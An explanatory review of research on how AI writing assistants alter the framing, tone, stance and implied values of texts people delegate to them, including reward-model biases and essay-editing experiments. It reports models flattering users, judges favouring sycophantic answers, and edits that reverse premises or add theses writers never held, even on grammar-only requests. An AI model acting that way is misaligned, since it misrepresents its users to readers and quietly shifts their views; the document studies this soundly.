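# How AI writing assistants shift the framing, tone and values of the documents people delegate to them

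## What writing assistants do and how their influence is measured

A writing assistant is an AI system that suggests, drafts or rewrites text for a person who will send or sign it. The term covers autocomplete in email programs, "improve this" buttons in word processors, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude when someone asks them for a cover letter. Today's assistants run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. The person still decides what to send, but the text may take a firmer or weaker position than they would have taken, emphasize different aspects of the subject, or sound like someone else.

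Writing is one of the main uses of chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over roughly a million messages and found that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still listed writing among the leading uses of the product, which had more than a billion users. Anthropic (2026) reported that documents and reports were the main output of 20% of work conversations with Claude, and email drafts were the main output of another 7%.

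### Ways of delegating a text

People hand over a text in roughly four ways, which differ in how much they leave for the model to fill in.

An inline suggestion is a continuation that the system offers at the cursor while a person is writing. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied a set-up in which the suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds, and the writer could accept, edit or ignore it. The idea predates chatbots, and Kenneth Arnold and co-authors tested predictive text in studies of 2018 and 2020. According to Bhat and colleagues, this early work found that suggestions with a positive slant made people's writing more positive, and that suggestions in general made it more predictable.

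A person can also give the model a few points and ask for a draft. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Participants rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph. A model then received one of these three and produced a new paragraph. When it received only the rating, it had to supply the reasons as well as the wording. Participants could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time.

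A request to rewrite a finished text can mean anything from fixing commas to starting over. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) separates general revision, minimal edits, grammar correction, completion and expansion, because people in its user study had asked for help in such different ways. LinkedIn drew a similar distinction in July 2026, when it replaced its "enhance your post" tool with one that proofreads without changing the user's voice, according to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

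Finally, a person can name a topic and a purpose and have the model write the full draft. The amount of steering still varies widely. Anthropic found that in ordinary Claude chats and in Cowork, its tool for office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool for longer independent tasks, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

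An invented example shows what can move while the facts stay put. A resident writes to the local council:

> Closing the Mill Road library saves £200,000 a year, but the next one is four miles off and I'm against it.

A rewrite could change the framing, meaning which aspects the text presents and in what terms: "Closing the Mill Road library saves £200,000 a year and still leaves residents a library four miles away, though I'm against it." This presents the distance as a consolation instead of a loss. A rewrite could also change the tone: "I very much appreciate the £200,000 a year that closing the Mill Road library would save, but with the next one four miles away I must respectfully remain opposed." Or it could change the stance, meaning the position taken: "Closing the Mill Road library saves £200,000 a year but leaves the next one four miles off, so the decision needs careful thought."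 Someone checking the saving and the distance would pass all three versions. The second also carries an implicit value, meaning a priority conveyed but not stated, because it now puts deference to the council before the objection.

### Why an uninstructed model still has a voice

The model may have gone easy on the council without anyone telling it to. Bhat and colleagues point out that any assistant has to present some framings, examples and arguments rather than others, even if its makers want it to be neutral. When the user leaves a choice open, the model's training determines what it writes. The default voice is the tone, vocabulary and attitudes that a model produces when nobody asks for particular ones.

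Part of an assistant's writing style comes from pre-training, when developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Some kinds of writing are overrepresented in that text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, gives the em dash as an example. It is common in journalism and academic prose, and models use it far more than most people do.

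A second part comes from preference training, which teaches the model what counts as a good answer. The standard procedure has three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater marks the better one. The developers collect a great many such choices.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a single score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
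3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The usual formula for the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

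$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The chance that the rater picks A depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that preference labels show which answer raters preferred but not why, so a reward model trained on them can reproduce tendencies that nobody wanted. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that raters see pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the more confident one 60% of the time. To match those choices, the reward model has to score confident answers about 0.4 points higher. The third step then trains the model towards higher scores on every request. In an idealised version of that step, the odds of confident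 wording grow by a factor of $e^{0.4/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that started out confident half the time ends up confident about 98% of the time. Real training is messier and may stop well short of this, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters could become a fixed habit of the model.

There is decent evidence that the scores reflect such tastes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that longer answers are overrepresented among the preferred answers in preference data, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of what people prefer. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a preference for assertive language even where the confidence does not reflect correctness. Human raters may not be the only source of these tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025),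 language models acting as judges favoured the sycophantic answer, the one that flatters or defers to the user, about 75 to 85% of the time, while human judges favoured it only about half the time. Developers who let models do the rating would then get more agreeableness than people prefer.

According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models are sensitive to the styles of particular model families, whose output makes up much of the openly available preference data. Training can therefore push a model towards phrasing that is "familiar" to the reward model, whatever its quality. Much of this research uses open reward models, so applying it to a commercial assistant is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Raters also typically judge an answer from the point of view of the person who asked for it. This matters especially for delegated writing, because a letter to the council has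 another reader, whose reaction the rating procedure doesn't collect.

### How much writing is AI-assisted

The default voice also makes it possible to estimate how common AI text is. Detection software scores a text for patterns of wording that are more common in model output than in human prose. The resulting figures tend to miss AI text that a person has thoroughly reworked, because fewer of those patterns remain.

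Two recent estimates of AI writing across the web differ widely. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at about 24% of pages in all languages in August 2026, and at 32.8% of English-only pages. Both teams used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, and the same open detector. Pew counted the pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages, corrected for missed AI text and false alarms, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. These differences probably explain much of the gap. The corrected figure is the better estimate of the true share, but it depends more on a statistical model of the detectors'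 errors.

The two studies agree on which types of domain have the most AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 29.5% for .com pages, 14.6% for .org, and about 6% for both .edu and .gov. AI text is also more common on newer pages. In the Pew sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, but only 10 to 15% of pages have a date, and those are not a random subset.

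Figures for particular kinds of document are patchier, and some are already old. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* summarises work by Liang and co-authors on documents up to 2024. The same research attributed to language models nearly 14% of the text of United Nations press releases and just under 10% of the text of job postings by small firms. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found detectable AI text in around 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that the share for medical journal articles was 11.2% by March 2025. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis in which models had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

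The highest reported rates of AI writing are in texts people use to present themselves. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that 56% of the 2025 applicants to one American master's programme had submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme forbade it. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI-detection company Pangram flagged more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts in July 2026. According to 404 Media, the sample was collected from users of Pangram's browser extension who had agreed to share their data, so it may not represent what everyone on LinkedIn sees. The rate was much lower in financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, where *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) found detectable AI text in 105 of 32,516 reports, about 0.3%.

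### Four kinds of measurement

To find out whether AI assistance changed anything that matters, researchers compare texts, question readers or writers, or observe what people do. The number of AI-assisted documents doesn't measure this.

Both people and models change a draft when they revise it, so it is more useful to compare a model's revision with a human's than with the original. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with 86 student essays from 2021, each with expert feedback and the student's own second draft. They had three models revise the same first drafts using the same feedback. This comparison shows what a model changes that the writer would have left alone, but not whether a reader would notice, and the writers in this study had no chance to reject the model's edits. Some of the measures are also abstract. An embedding, for example, represents a text as a list of numbers so that texts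 with similar meanings lie close together. Comparing embeddings shows roughly how far an essay has moved, but not which claims have changed.

Measuring how writing assistants affect readers' impressions requires asking readers. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 10,017 people rated paragraphs by 1,501 writers on 29 attributes, from the strength of the opinion to the writer's likely income, without knowing which paragraphs came from a model. Because each writer was represented by both kinds of text, the difference in ratings measures distortion, a systematic difference between how writers come across with and without assistance. It does not show which impression is accurate, since an expert who writes haltingly may seem less competent in their own words than they are. The ratings also do not establish that a reader would hire the writer or vote differently.

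Researchers can survey writers about the text or about their own views. In the same study, writers preferred the AI version in 63% of the paragraph pairs. Surveys are the only direct way to detect a shift in writers' views, such as the opinion changes that researchers have found after people write with slanted suggestions. But researchers cannot take writers' word for whether the assistant influenced them. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 writers over replays of their sessions and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Topics that the suggestions raised tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the analysis accounted for text that writers had accepted directly, yet the writers felt in full control. A sound study therefore assigns people at random to different assistants, or to none, and compares the groups' opinions afterwards.

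Random assignment is less informative when people can decide how much to use the tool. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an essay experiment in which 55 of 100 participants had access to a model, but 12 of the 55 refused to use it and others used it only lightly. Comparing everyone with access to everyone without it is still a fair test. But differences between heavy users and other participants may not be caused by the model, because heavy users chose how much to use it and may have had weaker opinions or less interest in the essay from the start.

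Behaviour, such as job applications or admission decisions, is the measure closest to what people care about, but it is usually the hardest to interpret. Isley and colleagues analysed 7,462 real applications and, after adjusting for around 400 variables, estimated that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. But applicants chose whether to use AI, so those who used it may have differed from those who did not in ways the records didn't capture. The programme had also banned AI, so the estimate may partly reflect readers penalising applicants they suspected of breaking the rules. An experiment that varies only the wording of a text avoids both problems, but researchers need an employer or university to let them run it on real applicants.

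## Four views of the influence

Researchers who agree on how to measure these effects can still disagree about whether writing assistants do harm. Four positions recur in the literature. Few researchers hold only one, and the same study sometimes provides evidence for two.

### Assistants change minds

This argument comes mainly from a group around Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell, whose co-authors include Jakesch, Bhat and Williams-Ceci. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, called the effect latent persuasion. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it doesn't require anyone to set out to convince an audience. A model that produces some opinions more readily than others makes those opinions easier to express, much as a pre-ticked box makes one choice easier. But the box is visible, while a model's leaning may be hidden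 from its users and even from its developers.

The argument has five steps.

1. People often start writing before they have settled what they think. They work it out as they go, by searching their memory for experiences and reasons.
2. An inline suggestion appears in the pause where that search would happen. According to Bhat and colleagues, the writer's question then changes from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?"
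3. Agreeing takes less effort than thinking of something, so writers accept sentences that they merely have no objection to.
4. They then reword the sentence and add examples from their own lives. People tend to find arguments more convincing when they have worked on them themselves, so this step can turn a suggestion into a belief.
5. Millions of people use the same few models, so a leaning too slight to notice in one essay can still matter across a population.

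The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they felt in control partly because they could delete whatever they disliked. But they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. Some who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined the topic. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that news media influence which issues people think about more than what they conclude.

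Jakesch and colleagues were less sure how the fourth step works. Writers might learn something new from the suggestions, or defer to an assistant that seems expert. They might also infer their opinions partly from what they have just written. The team thought new information could not be the whole explanation, because the model's influence was visible from the first sentence instead of growing as the arguments accumulated.

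The fifth step is the most open to doubt, because small shifts add up only if they last and point the same way. If they do, they need not affect many people to matter. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman says that flipping an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. He himself turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

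### Assistants misrepresent writers and flatten differences

An AI assistant may lead readers to misjudge a writer even if it doesn't change the writer's opinions. Readers infer things about the writer from a text, such as how sure, educated or angry they are, and Röttger and colleagues assume that these inferences affect how readers treat the writer. If the confidence came from the assistant, readers will still attribute it to the person who signed the text.

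Asking writers to approve the text may not solve this. The writers in that research wanted to seem clearer but did not want to seem more extreme. Readers tended to form both impressions together, and writers generally accepted text that produced both. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to build a less distorting assistant when users prefer the distorting one.

Abdulhai and colleagues make the stronger claim that assistants change the intended meaning as well as the manner, even when the user asks only for grammar corrections. They argue that many people recognise the feel of AI prose, but fewer notice when the conclusion has changed. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found instead that rewriting preserved the core content and reduced the variety of styles. Both teams compared embeddings, but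 only Abdulhai and colleagues had human revisions to compare against.

Losing only the writer's style could still matter. Psychologists use the way people write to study personality and social background, and to look for signs of depression. If an assistant makes everyone's sentences similar, those clues become harder to find, even when it keeps every fact.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, extend the argument from individual writers to whole societies. A model that learns to predict likely words favours common expressions over rare ones, so people who use the same model move towards the same style. That style reflects English-speaking and well-off populations, who are overrepresented in the training text. Users pick up the style, and their writing helps to train later models. The style may also spread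 to people who never use an assistant. Dehghani suggests in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that they imitate AI prose to sound equally influential.

The more serious concern in the review is that assistants could make people think alike. Groups solve problems better when their members approach them differently, and the review cites theoretical work in which decisions get worse overall when everyone relies on the same algorithm, even a good one. An assistant could therefore help each person while harming the group in a way that no member would notice. The weakest part of this argument is the inference from similar prose to similar thought. The review recommends studies that follow people over time, because few exist.

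### Assistance is a net gain

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) sets out two explanations for why employers prefer well-written résumés. On the "clarity view", good writing helps the employer see what the applicant can do. On the "signaling view", the writing is itself evidence of ability, because able people tend to write better.

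Both explanations predict that assistance will get more people hired. If the assistant has hidden a useful signal, employers will hire weaker workers and be disappointed, but if it has only made applicants easier to understand, employers should be as satisfied as before. In a large field experiment on an online labour market, assistance increased hiring, and the researchers found no sign that employers were disappointed. The lead author now publishes as Emma Wiles, and the journal version, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

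The economists also offer a simple model of the market. Any worker can reveal their ability by writing a good résumé, but this takes some people more effort than others, regardless of how productive they are. An assistant reduces the effort, so more workers show what they can do. Those who struggle most with writing have the most to gain, and nobody deceives the employer. These results depend mainly on the assumption that writing effort is unrelated to productivity, which is plausible for a designer but much less so for a copywriter.

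The experiment has two further limits. It dates from 2021 and used a tool that marked errors and suggested improvements, so applicants still had to write the text themselves. A chatbot that writes the whole résumé might hide more about the applicant. The experiment also could not show whether applicants who got help took jobs from others. The economists expected this effect to be small, and perhaps even welcome, on a platform where newcomers compete with established workers.

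Writers' own judgements are the other main support for this view. In the research by Röttger and colleagues, writers usually preferred the AI version to their own, and in just over half of those cases they said that it reflected their opinion better. They had already finished their own paragraph, so they were probably not choosing the AI version to save effort. Warning another group of writers about the distortions made no reliable difference to their choices. Writers are presumably the best authority on what they meant. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues described what Naaman's group would call agenda-setting as help. The writer said that they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech unaided, and that suggestions helped to get the thought started.

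### Wording matters less than supposed

Even if all of this is true, it could make little difference to what people do. Two separate arguments support the view that the effects are small, one about job advertisements and one about experiments on opinion, and no single group of researchers defends both.

Employers have tried to attract more women by removing stereotypically masculine words from their job advertisements. According to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*, Castilla and Rho concluded that such wording makes no practical difference to how men or women respond to a vacancy. Castilla points to other influences, including whether people think of the occupation as men's or women's work, the employer's reputation, and what current and former staff post online. Compared with these, the choice between "supportive" and "assertive" may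 matter very little.

The same reasoning applies wherever readers have other information and something at stake. Someone choosing a job will look at the pay and the duties, and a manager who reads a colleague's email already knows the colleague. The reasoning applies least when readers have only the text, as with a stranger's post or an anonymous application.

The best-known experiments on whether assistants change writers' opinions used models that researchers had instructed to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues made their model strongly opinionated to find out what such a model could do. In early trials, it followed the writer's lead when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the team added a second hidden instruction to stop this. An everyday assistant has no such instruction and may mostly help people say what they already think. Jakesch and colleagues themselves expected their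 participants' change of opinion to be short-lived and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising.

In reply, Bhat and colleagues note that their participants used the assistant once, while real users return to it repeatedly and other people read what they write. They also treat an opinionated model as an extreme case of the selecting that every assistant does. An assistant's owner could also bias it on purpose, which Naaman calls "a very plausible scenario" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. These are good reasons to expect some effect outside the laboratory, but they don't establish its size. Bhat and colleagues limit their strongest conclusions to assistants that offer opinionated suggestions.

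### How far the views are compatible

All four views could be true of the resident who wrote to the council about the Mill Road library. The resident might prefer the assistant's letter to their own, with good reason. The councillors might overestimate how calm and well educated the resident is. The resident might end up slightly less opposed to the closure, and the council might close the library anyway because the budget had already settled the matter.

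It is less obvious how assistance could make writing both clearer and less revealing. A small model helps here. Suppose that an employer's impression of an applicant is

$$t = a + bq + e$$

where $q$ is the applicant's ability and $b$ is how strongly ability shows in the text. The term $e$ covers unrelated things that affect the impression, such as a capable person's shaky English, and $a$ is a general level that applies to everyone. If ability and the unrelated influences are independent, the share of the variation in impressions that reflects ability is

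$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma_q^2}{b^2\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $q$ and $e$. If assistance makes writing clearer, it reduces $\sigma_e$. If it makes strong and weak applicants sound alike, it reduces $b$. It may also raise $a$, which flatters everybody until employers adjust.

If $b$, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ all equal 1 (invented numbers), half of the variation in impressions reflects ability. Halving $\sigma_e$ raises that share to 80%, while halving $b$ lowers it to 20%. Halving both leaves the share at 50%, although the variance of the impressions falls by three-quarters. So texts can become much more alike without the employer learning any less about ability from them. Neither evidence that texts have converged nor evidence that people like the clearer text is enough to show whether readers have lost information.

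The claim that assistants change writers' minds is also in some tension with the claim that they misrepresent writers. If a rewritten letter expresses firmer opposition than the writer felt, but the writer then comes to feel that way, the letter is accurate by the time anyone reads it. When a writer says the AI version reflects their opinion better, the assistant may have found the right words, or the writer's opinion may have changed to fit them. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure the opinion before the writing starts and again afterwards.

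### The questions that divide them

1. Does an assistant change what a text says when the writer asked only for better wording? If readers find the same claims and the same stance in both versions, the case for a net gain is stronger. If the stance moves further than it does when people revise their own work, the charge of misrepresentation is stronger.

2. Do readers judge writers more or less accurately? Researchers would have to compare readers' impressions with something independent, such as a knowledge test or later performance at work. Greater accuracy would support the clarity argument, and lower accuracy would support Röttger and colleagues' concern. Higher ratings alone would fit either.

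3. Does an ordinary assistant, with no instruction to take a side, change its users' opinions? A lasting shift in a consistent direction would bear out Naaman and his co-authors. If opinions don't move, or return to where they were within days, the laboratory results matter much less.

4. Does the variety that disappears from writing carry information? If it consists mostly of mistakes and awkward phrasing, little is lost. If people's backgrounds become harder to recognise, or their ideas become more alike, Sourati and Dehghani are right to worry.

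5. Does the wording of a job advertisement change who applies? Castilla and Rho's position would gain support if real applicants responded alike to differently worded advertisements for the same job at the same pay. A clear change in the mix of applicants would count against it.

6. Do the benefits survive once everyone has an assistant? Better matches between workers and jobs across the whole market would be a real net gain. If applicants with help merely displace others, or employers stop trusting written applications, the individual benefits overstate the social one.

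7. Do people correct the assistant when the stakes are real? Careful editing of a government paper or a message to a friend would suggest that experiments with paid volunteers exaggerate the problem. If unwanted changes get through there too, human review is a weak safeguard.

8. Can developers reduce the unwanted influence and keep what people like? If they can, writers could have the benefits without misleading their readers. If users consistently reject the more faithful assistant, writers' preferences and readers' interests conflict, and better design may not be enough.

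## Whether AI editing changes what a text says

People who ask an AI assistant for better wording usually expect their claims to stay the same. Establishing whether they do is hard, because a model can replace nearly every word of an essay without changing its argument, or reverse the argument by changing one word. The main evidence that assistants alter meaning comes from two studies by Abdulhai and colleagues. In one, people wrote essays with access to a chatbot, and in the other, models edited essays that students had already written.

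### An experiment on money and happiness

In the first study, the team randomly gave 55 of 100 participants access to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and used the other 45 as a control group. All were native English speakers in the United States, and they wrote about the question "Does money lead to happiness?" A trial run with eight people had suggested that about half of those with access would barely use the model, so the team divided the 55 by how much they relied on it. The team classed 28 as light users because they said the model had produced less than 40% of their text and their chat logs supported this. The other 27 were heavy users.

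A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. If 30% of the control essays had been neutral (an invented figure), the heavy users' share would be about 51%. The paper reports the p-value as 0.017 in one place and below 0.036 in another. Either would count as statistically significant, but the groups are small.

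The bigger problem is that participants chose how heavily to use the AI, so this comparison is not randomized and may partly reflect heavy users having weaker opinions from the start. Abdulhai and colleagues state on their project page that they conditioned the results on this choice. Any effect is likely to be weaker across all 55 people with access. For example, if light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, the increase in neutral essays would shrink from 68.9% to about 34%.

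The published transcripts show two different routes to a neutral essay. One heavy user told the model to argue that people need some money for basic needs but money alone can't bring true happiness. The paper labels the result "a neutral balanced take", but that was the user's own thesis. Another asked for an objective opening, a subjective passage and a synthesis of the two, and then typed "Now reach a conclusion." The model answered that the relationship was "multifaceted", and the user kept this. The neutrality seems to come from the model's default voice only in the second case, where the user hadn't specified a conclusion.

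Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-written essays fail to convey their users' actual opinions. The study design doesn't fully support this inference, because the questionnaire before the essay covered AI and writing habits, not money and happiness. The AI judge may also have misclassified hedged, formal prose as neutral, which would make a difference in style look like a difference in stance. The heavy users did report that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice than the control group reported of theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

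### Editing essays from 2021

The editing study compared models' revisions of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions. It avoids the problem of self-selection because the writers had no choice about using AI. The essays argued for or against self-driving cars. The team gave them to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five different instructions, both with and without an expert's comments on each draft.

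When the instruction was simply to revise the essay, the models changed the language far more than the students had.

| Frequency compared with the first draft | Students' revisions | Models' general revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | typically within 5% | down 40–60% |
| Adjectives | typically within 5% | up 57–90% |
| Positive words | typically within 5% | up 37–54% |
| Negative words | typically within 5% | up 24–38% |

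The figures for positive and negative words come from a lexicon that links English words to emotions. They support a smaller increase than the rough doubling described in the paper's introduction. The models' versions also scored higher on a standard word-count measure of analytical (formal and logical) language. In the essay experiment, heavy users also cited statistics and expert opinion more often, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience.

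Emotional and analytical language both increase, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest this may be because preference training favours whatever convinces most people, which would include both. This is speculation, but it fits the way reward models work. The loss of pronouns has a clearer connection to meaning. When "I'm against it" becomes "there are concerns", readers can no longer tell from the sentence who objects.

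### How far the texts moved

To measure changes in meaning, the team used sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A neural network that developers have trained on many pairs of texts computes each list, which is often several hundred numbers long. The usual comparison between two lists $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

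If each text were represented by only two numbers, the cosine similarity between $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$ would be $(12 + 12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

The students' revisions changed their essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and mostly in the same direction, whichever model was used. This happened even with the instruction that the paper calls "minimal edits", but that prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Such wording encourages a model to rephrase everything, and the models did, cutting pronouns by 31–56%.

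The prompt that asked only for a grammar revision had much smaller effects. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.240 for its "minimal" rewrites. For Gemini the figures were 0.039 and 0.347. According to a second embedding model, including the expert's comments roughly tripled the movement from grammar edits. Those comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models had conflicting instructions. Most people who ask an assistant to fix their grammar don't attach an expert's critique of their argument, so the smaller figures are the better guide to ordinary use.

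The team also measured how much of the vocabulary changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each version of the text, divide the count of every word by the total number of words. This gives the word shares $P$ for the draft and $Q$ for the revision.
2. Average the two sets of shares to get $M = (P + Q)/2$.
3. Measure how far each version is from that average, and take the mean of the two results.

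$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The measure is 0 when each word makes up the same share of both texts, and 1 when the texts have no words in common. A word that is missing from one version adds nothing to that version's sum.

Suppose the letter about the Mill Road library had a vocabulary of only three words: "library", "I" and "residents". The draft uses "library" twice and "I" twice. The rewrite uses "library" twice and "residents" twice. In that order, the shares are

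$$P = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right), \quad Q = \left(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12\right), \quad M = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right)$$

For the draft, "library" contributes $\frac12\log_2 1 = 0$ and "I" contributes $\frac12\log_2 2 = \frac12$. For the rewrite, "library" contributes 0 and "residents" contributes $\frac12$. The divergence is $\frac12 \times \frac12 + \frac12 \times \frac12 = 0.5$. Some software reports the square root instead, which here is about 0.71. The paper labels its averages "mean distance", and "distance" usually refers to the square root, so the averages may be on that scale.

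The students' own revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3 for vocabulary replacement. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's essays exceeded 0.7. The "minimal" rewrites with expert comments averaged between 0.570 and 0.616, depending on the model, so they replaced more vocabulary than Claude Haiku's unrestricted revisions.

However, the divergence measures changes in vocabulary, not in claims. "The closure matters, not the saving" and "The saving matters, not the closure" say opposite things, but their divergence is zero because they contain the same words. If a model replaced every word with a perfect synonym, the divergence would be 1 even though the claim would be unchanged.

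### What happened to the conclusions

The editing study relies on examples to show how edits affect a text's conclusions. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and that the country was therefore "perhaps" not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Its version still concluded that America was not ready, at least until the country could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the premise, so the conclusion no longer followed.

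Other changes are less obvious. A second student concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". In GPT-5 mini's "minimal" version, the cars "present serious trade-offs" and "offer real benefits for certain groups". Its grammar edit kept the claim that they would be a hindrance but limited it to "the near term", and added a recommendation to continue cautious testing, which the student had not made. When the student revised the essay, they left the closing paragraph unchanged.

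One student's draft had no clear thesis. The student was wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one, but also listed their benefits. The student's own revision argued that "we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society". GPT-5 mini's general revision added nearly the opposite thesis: "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology".

These cases show that a model can change a writer's position, but they don't show how often it happens. The last one also shows a weakness of the embedding comparison, which could easily rank GPT-5 mini's "minimal" edit as a larger change than the student's own revision. The student added a thesis and new arguments about jobs and attention but kept most of the original sentences, so the embedding may have moved only a little. GPT-5 mini reworded almost every sentence of the same draft but still presented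 the writer as wary and unwilling to buy.

### Whether style alone could explain the movement

Sourati and colleagues concluded, more reassuringly, that polishing preserves a text's core content. They had three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrite stories, research abstracts, news articles, personal essays, social media posts and political speeches. The twelve instructions ranged from "rephrase" to a request to make the text more formal without adding or removing content. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Four members of the team also compared 20 pairs of Reddit stories and gave an average rating of 2.97, on a scale where 3 meant only minor differences in the information conveyed.

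The human check is useful but small, and the raters belonged to the research team. Most stories also don't take a position on a question, so the edits had little stance to change. A similarity score of 0.95 has no fixed meaning, because scores depend on the embedding model. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the same GPT-5 mini grammar edits produced a measured shift of 0.051 with one embedding model and 0.013 with another. Interpreting a score requires a baseline from the same embedding model, such as the similarity between two people's essays on the same topic.

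The two teams' results are also more compatible than they look. Sourati and colleagues asked how close each rewrite stayed to its original, while Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether rewrites moved further than human revisions and in a common direction. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and thousands of rewrites could each stay within that angle of their originals while all shifting in the same direction.

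An edited text may also score as highly similar to the original even though its stance has changed. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether embedding models could find arguments for or against a given claim. On one test set, about 40% of the arguments that the best standard model retrieved were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training reduced this to 2%, so embeddings can be trained to represent stance, but ordinary ones mostly represent the topic. If an edit reversed a premise in an essay about self-driving cars, it might barely lower the similarity score.

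Conversely, an embedding may move when only the style has changed. This surely accounts for some of the movement that Abdulhai and colleagues measured, since their "minimal" rewrites changed so much wording. The direct test would be to have people rewrite essays in a formal, impersonal style while keeping an agreed list of claims, then check whether the embeddings move as far as they do under a model's edits.

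Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, come closest to separating tone from content. They took messages that human annotators had already rated for qualities such as hostility and politeness, had four small open models polish them with the instruction to keep the meaning, and ran trained classifiers on both versions. Llama 3.1 8B made the heaviest edits, changing 36% of the words. On its versions, the classifiers identified the topic and the positive or negative sentiment about as well as before, but they kept only 42% of their ability to rank messages by hostility. A model can therefore remove much of the writer's attitude while leaving the subject recognisable.

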